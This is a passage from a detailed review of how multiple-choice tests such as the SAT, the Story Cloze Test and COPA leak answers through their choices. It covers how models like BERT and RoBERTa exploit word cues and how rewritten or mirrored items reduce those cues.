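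A later study of the revised SAT, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, again found that people scored much better than chance without the passages, and classed more than 60% of the questions as flawed. *"Passageless" Administration of the Nelson–Denny Reading Comprehension Test* (Ready, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2013) described the same problem in a test that clinicians can use to assess reading in adolescents and adults.

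Researchers disagreed about what this meant for the SAT's construct validity, or whether the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The dispute centered on the correlation between people's scores with and without the passages. In *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, Katz and two colleagues called this correlation more important than the finding that people could answer correctly without the passages. They argued that if the same people do well either way, something other than reading the passage must account for much of the score.

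Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, explained the correlation differently. They argued that a student without the passage pools hints from all the questions about it and looks for a theme that ties them together, much as a reader does with the passage itself. The same skill would then raise scores both with and without the passage. As evidence, they showed that when a missing passage had more questions, students guessed a larger share of the answers correctly and the correlation was higher. They concluded that the reading section was probably valid.

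Their evidence is good support for pooling, and it fits what Powers and Wilson's students said they did. It doesn't establish that pooling accounts for all of the success, and the correlation by itself can't separate the two explanations, because both predict it. (Freedle and Kostin, like Powers and Wilson, published with the Educational Testing Service, which then produced the SAT.)

Pooling hints across questions can't explain the 78 right answers on the Story Cloze Test, because each pair of endings comes from a different story. A reader might still combine the hints within a pair, such as the headaches and the optometrist. But two short sentences contain far fewer hints than a whole set of SAT questions, so the annotator probably relied more on general knowledge and tone.

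### Partial knowledge and informed guessing

A test-taker who doesn't know the answer can still make an informed guess by ruling out some of the choices and picking from the rest. With four choices, ruling out one wrong answer raises the chance of a right answer from 25% to 33%, and ruling out two raises it to 50%. With two choices, ruling out the wrong one leaves only the right one. A reader of the Story Cloze endings can therefore choose correctly without knowing that glasses can cure headaches, as long as the ending about sneakers looks wrong.

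Ordinary marking doesn't show how much a pupil knows, because a lucky guess earns the same point as full knowledge. Lau, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Robustness of Number Right Elimination Testing (NRET) Scoring Method for Multiple-Choice Items*, tested a scheme that gives credit for some partial knowledge. Pupils choose one answer and mark each remaining choice as either wrong or unsure. They earn a point for the right answer and a point for each wrong choice they rule out, but lose three if they rule out the right answer. On a question with four choices, a pupil who knows everything scores 4. One who guesses the right answer but can't rule anything out scores 1. One who picks the wrong answer after correctly ruling out two others scores 2, more than the lucky guesser.

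The team tried this on 449 pupils aged 13 and 14 in 19 Malaysian schools, using 40 mathematics and 40 science questions. The new scores were more reliable than ordinary scores for the same responses. Lau (2010), in *Practicality and robustness of number right elimination testing (NRET) for multiple-choice items*, had earlier studied 1,145 pupils in 30 schools and found little guessing under the scheme. A further study by the team in 2011 also found that it reduced guessing and gave credit for partial knowledge. All these pupils could see the questions, so the results don't measure what anyone can do from the choices alone. They do show that a right answer can come from very different amounts of knowledge. Nobody has applied such a scheme to the Story Cloze endings, where it could separate the annotator's firm judgements from his hunches.

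### Do people and programs guess the same items?

Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, used a program to find the questions that people can guess. They trained it to answer reading questions without the passage, and measured its uncertainty by what they called the effective number of options:

$$N=2^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_{y}P(y)\log_2 P(y),$$

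where $P(y)$ is the probability the program gives to choice $y$. If all four choices are equally likely, $N$ is 4, and if one is certain, $N$ is 1. One of their examples asks for the name of Mina's sister and offers Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Ruling out David and treating the other three as equally likely gives an $N$ of 3.

Three graduate students then answered 200 questions without the passages. On the 100 where the program's confidence was highest, the students were right 91.7% of the time and the program 99.0%. On the 100 where it was lowest, the students scored 31.7% and the program 24.3%, while guessing would score 25%. So the students and the program needed the passage for largely the same questions. Because the questions came from the two extremes, averaging these figures wouldn't give a human score for a whole test.

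In a second comparison, the students answered 100 other questions, first without the passage and then with it. The passage raised their accuracy by about 70 points on the questions where it had most reduced the program's uncertainty, and by under 25 points where it had reduced it least.

Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, reached a different conclusion using their own test. People and a program tended to choose the same wrong answers when they had the passage, but guessed in fundamentally different ways without it. The researchers designed the questions to resist guessing. The choices had to be similar in length, a wrong answer should preferably not be the opposite of the right one, and one wrong answer had to sound plausible to someone who had not read the passage. Without the passage, a program scored 37.2% on these questions and 47.1% on RACE, a widely used set of English exam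 questions from Chinese schools. The two studies are compatible if people and programs both notice an absurd choice but guess differently when there isn't one.

For *PoTeC*, a German collection of eye-movement recordings, researchers put the comprehension questions online without the texts. Each question had four choices, and people scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, whether or not they were graduates.

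## Word imbalances in COPA and the models that learned them

The style classifier that Schwartz and colleagues built for the Story Cloze Test scored only 53.2% on COPA. On 500 questions, random guessing would score at least that high about one time in twelve. So in 2017, COPA looked better built than the Story Cloze Test, because its answer choices seemed to contain almost no clues about which one was correct.

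Kavumba and colleagues reached a different conclusion two years later. For *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, they took RoBERTa, a language model that had learned to fill in missing words in a large body of text, and fine-tuned it on COPA's development questions without the premises. They then gave it the test questions, again without the premises. Over three runs it averaged 59.6% (±2.3), which a coin would match about once in 100,000 attempts. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals its handler gave without meaning to.)

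The questions came from the same test, so the difference probably lies in the programs. The style classifier started with no information about English and had to learn everything from labelled sentences, of which COPA has few. The 355-million-parameter version of RoBERTa used here already contained a good deal of information about language and everyday events before it was trained on COPA. It could learn subtler patterns from a few hundred examples, and it could also choose whichever alternative was more ordinary.

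COPA's answer choices reveal the correct answer much less often than those of some other tests. If a program can identify the answers to some questions and guesses the rest, a score of 59.6% on COPA corresponds to identifying 19% of the answers. The 72.5% that Cai and colleagues' network scored on Story Cloze endings corresponds to 45%. Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, found a far worse case in Commonsense Explanation, a test that asks which of three reasons explains why a statement such as "He drinks apple" makes no sense. Given only the three reasons, RoBERTa chose correctly 85.4% of the time, which corresponds to identifying 78% of the answers.

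### Measuring how much one word gives away

To look for the source of the 59.6%, Kavumba and colleagues counted words in the 500 development questions. They used three measures from Niven and Kao's *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019). Let $n$ be the number of questions, $T_j^{(i)}$ the set of words in choice $j$ of question $i$, $\neg j$ the other choice, and $y_i$ the position of the right choice. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise.

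The applicability of a word $k$ is the number of items in which exactly one of the choices contains it:

$$\alpha_k=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\exists j:\;k\in T_j^{(i)}\wedge k\notin T_{\neg j}^{(i)}\big]$$

Its productivity is the share of those items in which the choice with the word is right:

$$\pi_k=\frac{1}{\alpha_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\exists j:\;k\in T_j^{(i)}\wedge k\notin T_{\neg j}^{(i)}\wedge y_i=j\big]$$

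Its coverage is the share of all items to which it applies:

$$\xi_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{n}$$

In one COPA item, a woman hummed to herself and the test-taker must choose the cause. The right alternative is "She was in a good mood" and the wrong one is "She was nervous". The words "a" and "in" appear only in the right alternative, so each counts in its favour. The word "was" is in both, so it can't help anyone choose and doesn't count. In another item, a man broke his toe, and the alternatives are "He got a hole in his sock" and "He dropped a hammer on his foot". Here "a" is in both alternatives, and "in" appears only in the wrong one, so it counts in favour of the wrong answer.

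The five words with the highest coverage are all short and common. The table's counts of right and wrong alternatives are calculated from the published percentages.

| Word | Applicability | In the right alternative | In the wrong alternative | Productivity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 106 | 61 | 45 | 57.5% | 21.2% |
| the | 85 | 33 | 52 | 38.8% | 17.0% |
| to | 82 | 33 | 49 | 40.2% | 16.4% |
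| was | 55 | 34 | 21 | 61.8% | 11.0% |
| in | 47 | 26 | 21 | 55.3% | 9.4% |

Suppose a program chooses the alternative with "a" in those 106 items and guesses in the other 394. It would get 61 right from the rule and about 197 from guessing, for a total of about 258 out of 500, or 51.6%.

Niven and Kao called a cue useful when its productivity is above $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of choices. With two choices, a productivity well below one half is just as useful, because a program can choose the alternative without the cue. The word "the" has a productivity of 38.8%, so the alternative that contains it is wrong in 52 of 85 items. A program that avoids "the" and guesses on the other items would score 51.9%, slightly more than one that looks for "a".

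It isn't clear why "the" marks wrong alternatives. One guess is that writers had to tie the wrong alternative to the scene in the premise, and "the" is the natural word for something already there.

These five words can explain only part of the 59.6%. Used on their own, they would add 1.6, 1.9, 1.6, 1.3 and 0.5 points to a guesser's score. If no two of them ever applied to the same item, a program using all five would score about 57%. The true figure is lower because they sometimes overlap, as "a" and "in" do in the item about humming. RoBERTa could also have used many other words in COPA.

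The imbalances in the word counts could also be due to chance. If a word were equally likely to appear in right and wrong alternatives, its counts would be at least as uneven as those for "a" about one time in seven, and at least as uneven as those for "the" about one time in twenty. Among hundreds of words, some will be this uneven by chance. An accidental imbalance in the development questions wouldn't help on the test questions, which is where the 59.6% comes from. So something in the alternatives does carry over from one set to the other, but the counts don't establish that it is these words.

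Schwartz and colleagues' classifier could also use words such as "a" and "the", so if those words accounted for most of RoBERTa's success, the classifier should have scored closer to RoBERTa. Kavumba and colleagues also suspected that right and wrong alternatives differ in how common their words are in English, but a classifier that used only word frequencies scored 53.5%, which they did not find significantly better than chance. Some of RoBERTa's advantage may therefore come from general knowledge about which events are likely. No published experiment separates the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the word imbalances.

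The test Niven and Kao studied, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, had a much stronger cue. A program reads a claim and a reason for it and picks which of two assumptions connects them. In the whole dataset, "not" could serve as a cue in 64% of the items and pointed to the right assumption in 61% of those. Guessing from that one word would score about 57%, the most that COPA's five words could achieve together. BERT, an earlier language model on which RoBERTa is based, scored up to 77% on the full task and up to 71% when it saw only the two assumptions.

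Even "not" was less reliable in some sets of questions than in others, with a productivity of 65% in the training set, 62% in the validation set and only 52% in the test set. BERT still did well on the test set, and Niven and Kao found that it depended less on "not" than simpler models did. They concluded that BERT had learned when to ignore the word and use other cues. A list of single words therefore probably underestimates what a model like BERT can learn from the answer choices.

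### Dividing the test into Easy and Hard questions

A model that can answer from cues alone may not rely on them when it also has the premise. To find out whether models relied on cues in the ordinary test, Kavumba and colleagues split the 500 test questions into 190 Easy ones, which the premise-blind RoBERTa got right in all three runs, and 310 Hard ones, which it got wrong at least once. A model that depends on cues should do much better on the Easy questions, even when it is given the premise.

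The labels are rough because guessing alone would make some questions Easy. Three independent random guesses would all be right for an eighth of the questions, or about 62 out of 500. If the program could use cues to answer 19% of the questions and guessed the others afresh in each run, about 96 questions would be Easy because of cues and about 50 because of luck, for a total of 146.

The actual total was 190, so the runs probably did not guess independently. They all started from the same trained network and learned from largely the same questions, so they would tend to choose the same answer, right or wrong. This makes it impossible to work out how many of the 190 were lucky, but probably more than a handful were.

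The Hard questions contain cues too. An average of 59.6% means about 298 right answers per run. The Easy questions supply 190 of them in every run, which leaves 108 right answers among the 310 Hard questions, or 35%, well below chance. On many Hard questions, therefore, the premise-blind program tended to choose the wrong alternative, perhaps because "a" was in the wrong sentence and "the" in the right one. Following the same cues will raise a model's score on the Easy questions and lower it on the Hard ones, so the gap between the groups reflects both effects.

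### Older programs as a comparison

A gap could also arise because the Easy questions are inherently easier. The early co-occurrence systems provide a check on this, because they were never shown which COPA alternatives were right and so could not have learned its writers' habits.

The choice of text made a large difference to the scores from counting word pairs. With 16 gigabytes of books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, the method scored 58.8%. Gordon, Bejan and Sagae (2011), in *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories*, used stories from weblogs instead, and the word counts did better than the other methods they compared. The score was 65.2% with about a million stories, only 1.9 gigabytes of text, and ten times as many stories raised it to just 65.4%. Gordon and colleagues attributed the whole gain over books to the similarity between COPA's questions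 and what people write about their own lives.

Shota Sasaki and colleagues improved on this in 2017 with a program that counted how often words and phrases occurred together in sentences expressing a cause. It reached 71.4%. Kavumba and colleagues compared three of these older programs with BERT and RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned on the development questions with the premises included. The fine-tuned models read the premise together with each alternative, cause first, and chose the alternative that they scored higher.

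| Program | Learned from COPA's answers | All questions | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase pairs in news text | no | 61.8% | 64.7% | 60.0% | 4.7 |
| Word pairs in weblog stories | no | 65.4% | 65.8% | 65.2% | 0.6 |
| Causal links (Sasaki and colleagues) | no | 71.4% | 75.3% | 69.0% | 6.3 |
| BERT | yes | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% | 12.0 |
| RoBERTa | yes | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% | 6.3 |

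BERT has by far the largest gap. It gained 8.6 points over Sasaki's program on the Easy questions and 2.9 on the Hard ones. Because there are more Hard questions than Easy ones, the Hard questions account for about a third of the overall improvement. Kavumba and colleagues therefore slightly overstated the Easy questions' share when they wrote that the improvement came almost entirely from them.

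They also looked for the words that moved BERT's scores. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the vector for word $t$, which measures how fast the score changes as that vector changes, the word's share of the total is

$$s_t=\frac{\lVert g_t\rVert}{\sum_{t'}\lVert g_{t'}\rVert}.$$

They compared ordinary BERT with BERT trained on Balanced COPA, a version in which every alternative is right once and wrong once. The average share for "woman" fell from 8.0% to 4.8%, the largest drop. In the original development questions, "woman" had a productivity of 0.25, so it usually appeared in the wrong alternative. The shares for "mother", "went" and "down", which usually appeared in the right one, also fell. These drops are consistent with BERT having learned word imbalances, but the pattern was unclear for less productive words, and RoBERTa showed no visible trend.

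### Did RoBERTa use the cues?

Kavumba and colleagues gave different answers about whether RoBERTa relies on superficial cues. They wrote in the abstract that it "does not appear to rely on superficial cues", but in their discussion of the results they wrote that its gap still suggested some reliance. In a heading in their slides for *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, they stated more bluntly that RoBERTa also exploits the cues, though less than BERT.

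Their own significance test supports the answer in the slides. It put the probability of a gap like RoBERTa's arising by luck at 0.0%, to one decimal place. That may be too low because, judging by the figures, the test may have counted answers to the same question in different runs as separate evidence. If the average is treated as one set of 500 answers, the gap is still about 2.2 standard errors, which would be significant at the usual 5% level.

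Some evidence supports the abstract as well. Sasaki's program has the same 6.3-point gap between Easy and Hard questions as RoBERTa, though it never learned from COPA's answers. RoBERTa beat it by 16.3 points on both sets, so cues can't explain why RoBERTa was so much better. But a gap in points shrinks as scores approach 100%, which makes a strong model look less dependent on cues. Comparing error rates avoids this problem. RoBERTa got 8.4% of Easy questions wrong and 14.7% of Hard ones, a ratio of 1.75. BERT got 16.1% and 28.1% wrong, also a ratio of about 1.75, while the ratio for Sasaki's program is only 1.26. By this measure, RoBERTa depended on whatever makes the Easy questions easy about as much as BERT did.

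The gap appeared again when Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa afresh for their 2021 study. The model scored 90.5% on the Easy questions and 83.9% on the Hard ones, while a smaller version scored 80.0% and 71.3%. These results used the same division of the questions, so they show that the gap is stable for this model family but not what causes it. The Easy questions had also been identified using RoBERTa, and any general preference it has for certain sentences would affect its answers both with and without the premise.

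Better evidence comes from varying the number of training questions. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) turned each COPA question into a passage with a gap to fill, so that RoBERTa could use its original training. They then fine-tuned the model on 8 to 100 examples.

| Training questions | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79.1% | 77.4% | 1.7 |
| 16 | 77.0% | 77.4% | −0.4 |
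| 32 | 77.7% | 76.8% | 0.9 |
| 64 | 80.2% | 78.1% | 2.1 |
| 96 | 83.7% | 80.4% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 84.6% | 80.0% | 4.6 |

With 32 training examples or fewer, RoBERTa scored about the same on both groups. The gap opened when the model trained on more of COPA's answers, as one would expect if it was learning the habits of COPA's writers. If the Easy questions had been much easier for it in general, the gap should have been there from the start. A change of a point or two could be noise, but the upward trend from 32 examples on is hard to reconcile with the 2019 abstract. RoBERTa probably did learn some cues, but they probably explain only a small part of its score.

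### Associations between the premise and the alternatives

The cues described so far are in the alternatives alone. A model can also connect a word in the premise with a word in an alternative, such as "toe" with "hammer", without working out what happened. A choices-only test can't detect this shortcut because it leaves out the premise, but the old co-occurrence programs used it, and COPA's makers tried to block it.

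Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda looked for such associations by shuffling the words in each alternative and leaving the premise unchanged. In one item, a host has cancelled a party, and the right alternative, that she was certain she had the flu, becomes "She had was she the certain flu". RoBERTa averaged 78% on these shuffled questions. It had scored about 18 points less on intact alternatives without the premise, and only about 10 points more in 2019 with both the premise and the alternatives intact. These differences are approximate because the experiments differ in other details.

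The shuffled-word test shows that COPA seldom depends on word order, but it doesn't show whether RoBERTa matched associated words or used the events they describe. The three researchers took the 78% as a sign that COPA contains superficial cues linking the premise to the alternatives. But COPA's alternatives are short. A person who saw "foot his on hammer a dropped He" could easily recover the event and see why a toe broke, and a model might do something similar.

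They next divided the test by whether most of the models had solved the shuffled version. With 100 training examples, RoBERTa scored 87.9% on intact questions whose shuffled versions the models had solved, and 54.2% on the rest. Part of this 33.7-point gap comes from how the questions were divided, because the second group consists of questions that RoBERTa had already failed once, and some of them may just be difficult. The gap still shows that the two kinds of giveaway are very different, since the same model's scores on the Easy and Hard questions differed by only 4.6 points.

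Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, took a program that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning and had it choose the alternative more similar to the premise. It scored 66.8%, almost as high as their fine-tuned BERT, which scored 69.5%. They then added the premise itself as a third alternative, which is as similar as possible but wrong, since an event doesn't cause itself. BERT's accuracy fell to 11.6%, compared with 59.3% when the third alternative was a random wrong one. RoBERTa's fell from 83.3% to 66.7%. Sasaki's program was unaffected. The fine-tuned models' training data never repeated the premise as an alternative, which may explain some of the drop, but the premise's similarity to itself clearly made them more likely to choose it.

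In another experiment, Han and Wang hid whether a question asked for a cause or an effect by putting its two sentences in random order, which reversed about half the questions. They expected a model that understood the direction to do as well as before on the unchanged half and to guess on the other, so RoBERTa's score would drop from 86.3% to about 68%. It dropped only to 82.8%, and BERT's barely changed, from 69.5% to 69.0%.

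That benchmark is probably too strict, because one alternative can still be the more sensible choice when cause and effect are swapped. For example, the hole in the sock, a wrong alternative, is neither a likely cause nor a likely effect of a broken toe. Even so, the models could answer most COPA questions while making little use of the order of events. Removing word imbalances would not fix this, because a model could still compare the premise with each alternative.

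### What became of these models

BERT dates from 2018 and RoBERTa from 2019, and their COPA scores are now out of date. According to Han and Wang, the best published score for a fine-tuned model had reached 98.4% by 2021. Roemmele and Gordon found that, given the same four worked examples, Llama 2 70B scored 97.6% and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with only 2.7 billion parameters, scored 90.2%.

Cues in COPA's alternatives can't explain results like that. Llama 2 got 12 of the 500 questions wrong. Even if all 12 were Hard questions, it would still have got 96% of the Hard questions right, compared with 35% for the premise-blind RoBERTa. Four examples are also too few to teach a model much about how often right answers contain "a" or "the", as the results with 8 to 32 examples suggest. And if Llama 2 had memorised the answers, it wouldn't have needed cues.

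## Rewriting the tests so that the choices give nothing away

### A second Story Cloze Test

Sharma and colleagues set out to replace the Story Cloze Test with a version whose endings contained fewer cues. To measure their progress, they built a choices-only classifier, a logistic regression like the one Schwartz and colleagues used, but with added ratings of each ending's sentiment and grammatical complexity. After training on the validation set of SCT-v1.0, it scored 71.5% on the test set. They also counted words and found that "pizza" is common in wrong endings. They suggested that writers who had to replace something in a right ending with something wrong quickly thought of a common item such as pizza.

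The team collected 5,000 new five-sentence stories and tried two sets of instructions for writing wrong endings:

- **Write both endings.** As in 2016, workers saw the first four sentences and wrote a right and a wrong ending. Under the new rules, both endings had to stay on the story's subject, their lengths could differ by at most two words, and their tone had to be similar where possible.
- **Edit the real ending.** Workers saw the whole story and changed its last sentence so that the story no longer made sense. The new sentence had to make sense by itself and stay within three words of the original's length. Simply putting "not" in front of a verb or a description was against the rules.

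At this stage, the choices-only classifier scored 70.9% on endings from the first method and 69.5% on endings from the second, both close to the 71.5% it scored on the old test. The team chose the second method, editing, although a difference of 1.4 points is weak evidence that it works better.

Editing also removed one of the original precautions. In 2016, one person other than the story's author wrote both endings. Now the right ending is the author's own last sentence, and the wrong one is someone else's edit of it. Schwartz and colleagues had found that original and wrong endings were the easiest kinds to tell apart, with 75.6% accuracy. Editing keeps much of the original wording, which should make the two harder to distinguish, but it could have introduced new cues as well as removing old ones.

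Three other workers then checked each story with each of its endings. They said whether the story made complete sense, made sense until the last sentence, or failed to make sense for some other reason. The team kept an item only if all three judged both versions as intended. That left 3,142 items, which the team divided equally between the validation and test sets of SCT-v1.5. The answers to the test set are not public. As in 2016, nobody judged the endings without their stories.

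The wording of right and wrong endings did become more alike. The team compared how often each short sequence of words, characters or parts of speech occurred in right and in wrong endings. The standard deviation of these differences fell from 13.9 to 7.0 for words, from 12.4 to 6.3 for characters and from 16.4 to 7.5 for parts of speech. The new test has 16% fewer items, which lowers the counts a little, but not enough to explain a fall of about half.

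### Why the scores fell

The choices-only classifier scored 64.4% on the new test set, down from 71.5% on the old one. The best system on the old test was a linear model by Snigdha Chaturvedi, Haoruo Peng and Dan Roth, which rates how well an ending fits the story's events, emotions and topics. Its score fell from 77.6% to 60.8%. Sharma and colleagues concluded that it had picked up the biases of the old endings without really understanding the stories.

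That conclusion depends on the programs' training data. A classifier trained on the old validation set has learned the old writers' habits. If the new writers followed different rules and developed different habits, its score would fall even if the new endings contained just as many cues. The paper identifies the old validation set as the training data for the 71.5% score, but doesn't identify the training data for the 64.4% or 60.8% scores.

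The slides for the team's talk, *Tackling the Biases in the Story Cloze Test Endings* (Sharma, Allen and colleagues, 2018), report that the same classifier scored 55.8% on the new test, not the 64.4% reported in the paper. They also report 55.6% for the style classifier of Schwartz and colleagues. The lower figure for the first classifier may come from training on old items and the higher one from training on new items, which would mean that the old cues had mostly stopped working but the new endings had cues of their own. This is a guess, because neither the paper nor the slides explain the difference.

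A change of training data can't affect programs that never learned from labelled pairs, so their scores offer a partial check. Two rules that match the tone of the ending to the story stayed at about 50% and 52%. A rule that chooses the ending whose words are closer in meaning to the story's rose from 53.9% to 59.4%, too large a change to be luck. This is possibly because the right endings now come from the stories' own authors, who may keep closer to the words they have been using. The new test was therefore not harder for every kind of program. The large falls were among programs that learned from labelled pairs, as expected whether the cues had gone or only changed.

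Better evidence comes from *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (Cui, Che and colleagues, 2019), which does name its training data. For the new test, Cui and colleagues trained on its 1,571 validation items and submitted the model that had done best on the old test, a version of BERT with an added component that compares the two endings. Given only the endings, it scored 80.6% on the old test and 69.1% on the new one. If the model could identify some answers and guessed the rest, it identified 61% of the answers on the old test and 38% on the new one. So the rewriting probably removed a good part of the cues, but a model trained on the new items can still find plenty.

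Li, Ding and Liu (2019), in *Story Ending Prediction by Transferable BERT*, did the reverse, training on old items and testing on new ones. They first trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, then trained it on the 1,871 items of the old test set. When given the stories, it scored 90.3% on the new test, only 1.5 points below its score on the old one.

| Program | Sees the story | Trained for the new test on | SCT-v1.0 | SCT-v1.5 |
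|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices-only classifier, paper | no | not stated | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Choices-only classifier, slides | no | not stated | 71.5% | 55.8% |
| Schwartz and colleagues' style classifier | no | not stated | 72.4% | 55.6% |
| BERT, Cui and colleagues | no | new items | 80.6% | 69.1% |
| Chaturvedi, Peng and Roth's system | yes | not stated | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| GPT, an early OpenAI model | yes | not stated | 86.5% | 81.1% |
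| BERT, Cui and colleagues | yes | new items | 90.1% | 82.0% |
| BERT, Li and colleagues | yes | old items | 91.8% | 90.3% |

The model trained on old items did better on the new test than the one trained on new items. The models also differ in other ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, but it shows that training on old items need not cause a large drop in performance. A clean comparison would require training one choices-only classifier on old items and another on new items, then testing both on both sets.

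The story also matters somewhat more in the new test, where it added about 13 points to the score of Cui and colleagues' model, compared with 9.5 on the old test. Most of that gain still comes from the fourth sentence. Removing it lowered the score by about seven points on either test, while removing any other sentence lowered it by half a point at most. In one of their examples, a wrestling match ends in a tie, and the endings are that Janet was content with the result and that she won the first-place trophy. Anyone who has read only the word "tie" can answer. Putting the four sentences in random order lowered the score by 0.8 points on the old test and about three on the new one, so the order of events still matters little.

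### Mirrored items for COPA

COPA has far fewer items than the Story Cloze Test, and its wrong alternatives were hard to write in the first place. For *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba and colleagues therefore kept every alternative and wrote new premises. The new premise makes the formerly wrong alternative right, and the result is a mirrored item:

| | Original item | Mirrored item |
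|---|---|---|
| Premise | The woman hummed to herself. | The woman trembled. |
| Question | What was the cause? | What was the cause? |
| She was in a good mood. | right | wrong |
| She was nervous. | wrong | right |

Five fluent English speakers with a background in language processing wrote 500 of these premises, one for each development question. They had to reuse as many words of the old premise as possible, keep its length and style, and avoid words that appeared in the alternatives. They also had to avoid any direct association between the new premise and its right alternative. The 500 old and 500 new items make up Balanced COPA.

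Mirroring guarantees that any fixed rule that ignores the premise gets exactly one item of each pair right. Call the two alternatives $a$ and $b$, and suppose that $a$ is right in the original item and $b$ in the mirrored one. A rule that ignores the premise is a function $f(a,b)$ that returns one of the two alternatives. Its input is the same for both items, so its output is too:

- If $f(a,b)=a$, the rule is right on the original item and wrong on the mirrored one.
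- If $f(a,b)=b$, it is wrong on the original item and right on the mirrored one.

Over $n$ pairs, the rule gets $n$ of the $2n$ items right, which is exactly 50%. This holds however complicated the rule is, whether it's a neural network or a preference for the word "a". A rule with some randomness also averages 50%. If it picks $a$ with probability $q$ each time, its expected number of right answers per pair is $q+(1-q)=1$.

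The word counts balance for the same reason. "In" appears only in the alternative about the good mood, so it counts once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. Every word that could serve as a cue, and every combination of words, now has a productivity of exactly one half.

The proof holds only if the same rule answers both items of a pair. A model that trains on the original item and is tested on the mirrored one may have learned that the good mood is right, and will then get the mirrored item wrong. Kavumba and colleagues prevented this by keeping both items of a pair together whenever they split the data into training and validation sets.

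The proof also doesn't cover rules that use the premise. A model could still match associated words in the premise and the alternatives, the shortcut that Han and Wang later studied. If old and new premises differed in style, a model could also learn to tell which ones dated from 2019, then follow COPA's old word imbalances on the original items and reverse them on the mirrored ones. The rule that a new premise should keep the old one's length and style makes this harder but can't rule it out.

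The most important limitation is that only the development half of COPA has mirrored items. The 500 test questions are unchanged, so the proof doesn't apply to them. A model can't learn cues from Balanced COPA's training questions, but one that already tends to choose the more ordinary of two events can still benefit from that tendency on the test.

Mirrored items are also slightly harder for people. The majority answer of three crowd workers was right on 97 of 100 items from Balanced COPA and on all 100 of the original items tested. That difference could easily be chance, but agreement between individual workers (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) also fell, from 0.973 to 0.798. In one original item, somebody receives a package in the mail, and the right effect is that the package makes them curious. In the mirrored item, they receive "someone's package", and the right effect is that they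 take it to the post office. A worker who reads quickly can miss the word "someone's", which changes the answer.

### What training on mirrored items changed

Kavumba and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the balanced items and compared them with models trained on the original development questions. They gave all the models the premises and evaluated them on the original test set. They labelled a test question Easy if a RoBERTa model without access to the premise always answered it correctly, and Hard otherwise. Balanced COPA has twice as many items as the original development set, so they also trained models on half of it.

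| Model | Training items | All questions | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 500 original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% | 12.0 |
| BERT | 500 balanced | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% | 4.0 |
| BERT | 1,000 balanced | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% | 0.3 |
| RoBERTa | 500 original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% | 6.3 |
| RoBERTa | 500 balanced | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% | 2.0 |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 balanced | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% | −0.1 |

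After training on all 1,000 balanced items, both models showed almost no gap between Easy and Hard questions. This is some of the best evidence that they had learned cues from COPA's own answers, because if the Easy questions had simply been easier, they should have stayed easier when the training data changed. A test of BERT's built-in predictor of whether one sentence follows another also suggests this. Without any training on COPA, the smaller version of BERT scored 66.2% on the Easy questions and 66.7% on the Hard ones, although the larger version showed a gap of 4.8 points.

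Kavumba and colleagues wrote that balanced training improved performance on Hard questions even when the training sets were the same size. But the gains were only 0.9 points for BERT and 0.1 for RoBERTa, and individual runs typically varied by two or three points. With 500 items, mirroring removed the advantage on Easy questions but had little other detectable effect. The gains with 1,000 items were clearer, at 2.5 and 3.7 points, but they may come largely from the extra training data. The equal-size comparison may be a little unfair to mirroring, though, because 500 balanced items contain fewer different sentences than 500 original ones.

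Neither model's accuracy fell close to chance once the cues were useless. When Niven and Kao balanced the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task in a similar way, BERT did fall to chance. Kavumba and colleagues suggested that the argument task requires more complex reasoning than COPA, much of which can be solved by association alone. They also pointed out that Niven and Kao had balanced their test by adding negations, to which BERT is rather insensitive.

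In their 2021 study, Kavumba and colleagues looked for a way to do without so many hand-written premises. They used meta-learning, in which a model practises learning as well as answering. The model first takes several ordinary training steps on small batches of original COPA questions:

$$w_i=w_{i-1}-\alpha\,\nabla E(w_{i-1};D_i)$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $E$ for its error on batch $D_i$, and $\alpha$ for the size of a step. After $k$ steps, the model answers a batch $B$ of balanced items. Its error there determines how to change the numbers it started from, with $\beta$ setting the size of the change:

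$$w_0\leftarrow w_0-\beta\,\nabla E(w_k;B)$$

If the model learned a cue during the practice steps that fails on balanced items, the second update tends to reduce its reliance on that cue. The method used 450 original questions and only 100 balanced ones.

| Model | Training | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | original | 86.4% | 90.5% | 83.9% |
| RoBERTa, large | balanced | 88.8% | 90.0% | 88.1% |
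| RoBERTa, large | meta-learning | 90.8% | 92.6% | 89.7% |
| RoBERTa, small | original | 74.6% | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| RoBERTa, small | balanced | 78.2% | 78.4% | 78.1% |
| RoBERTa, small | meta-learning | 82.0% | 87.9% | 78.4% |

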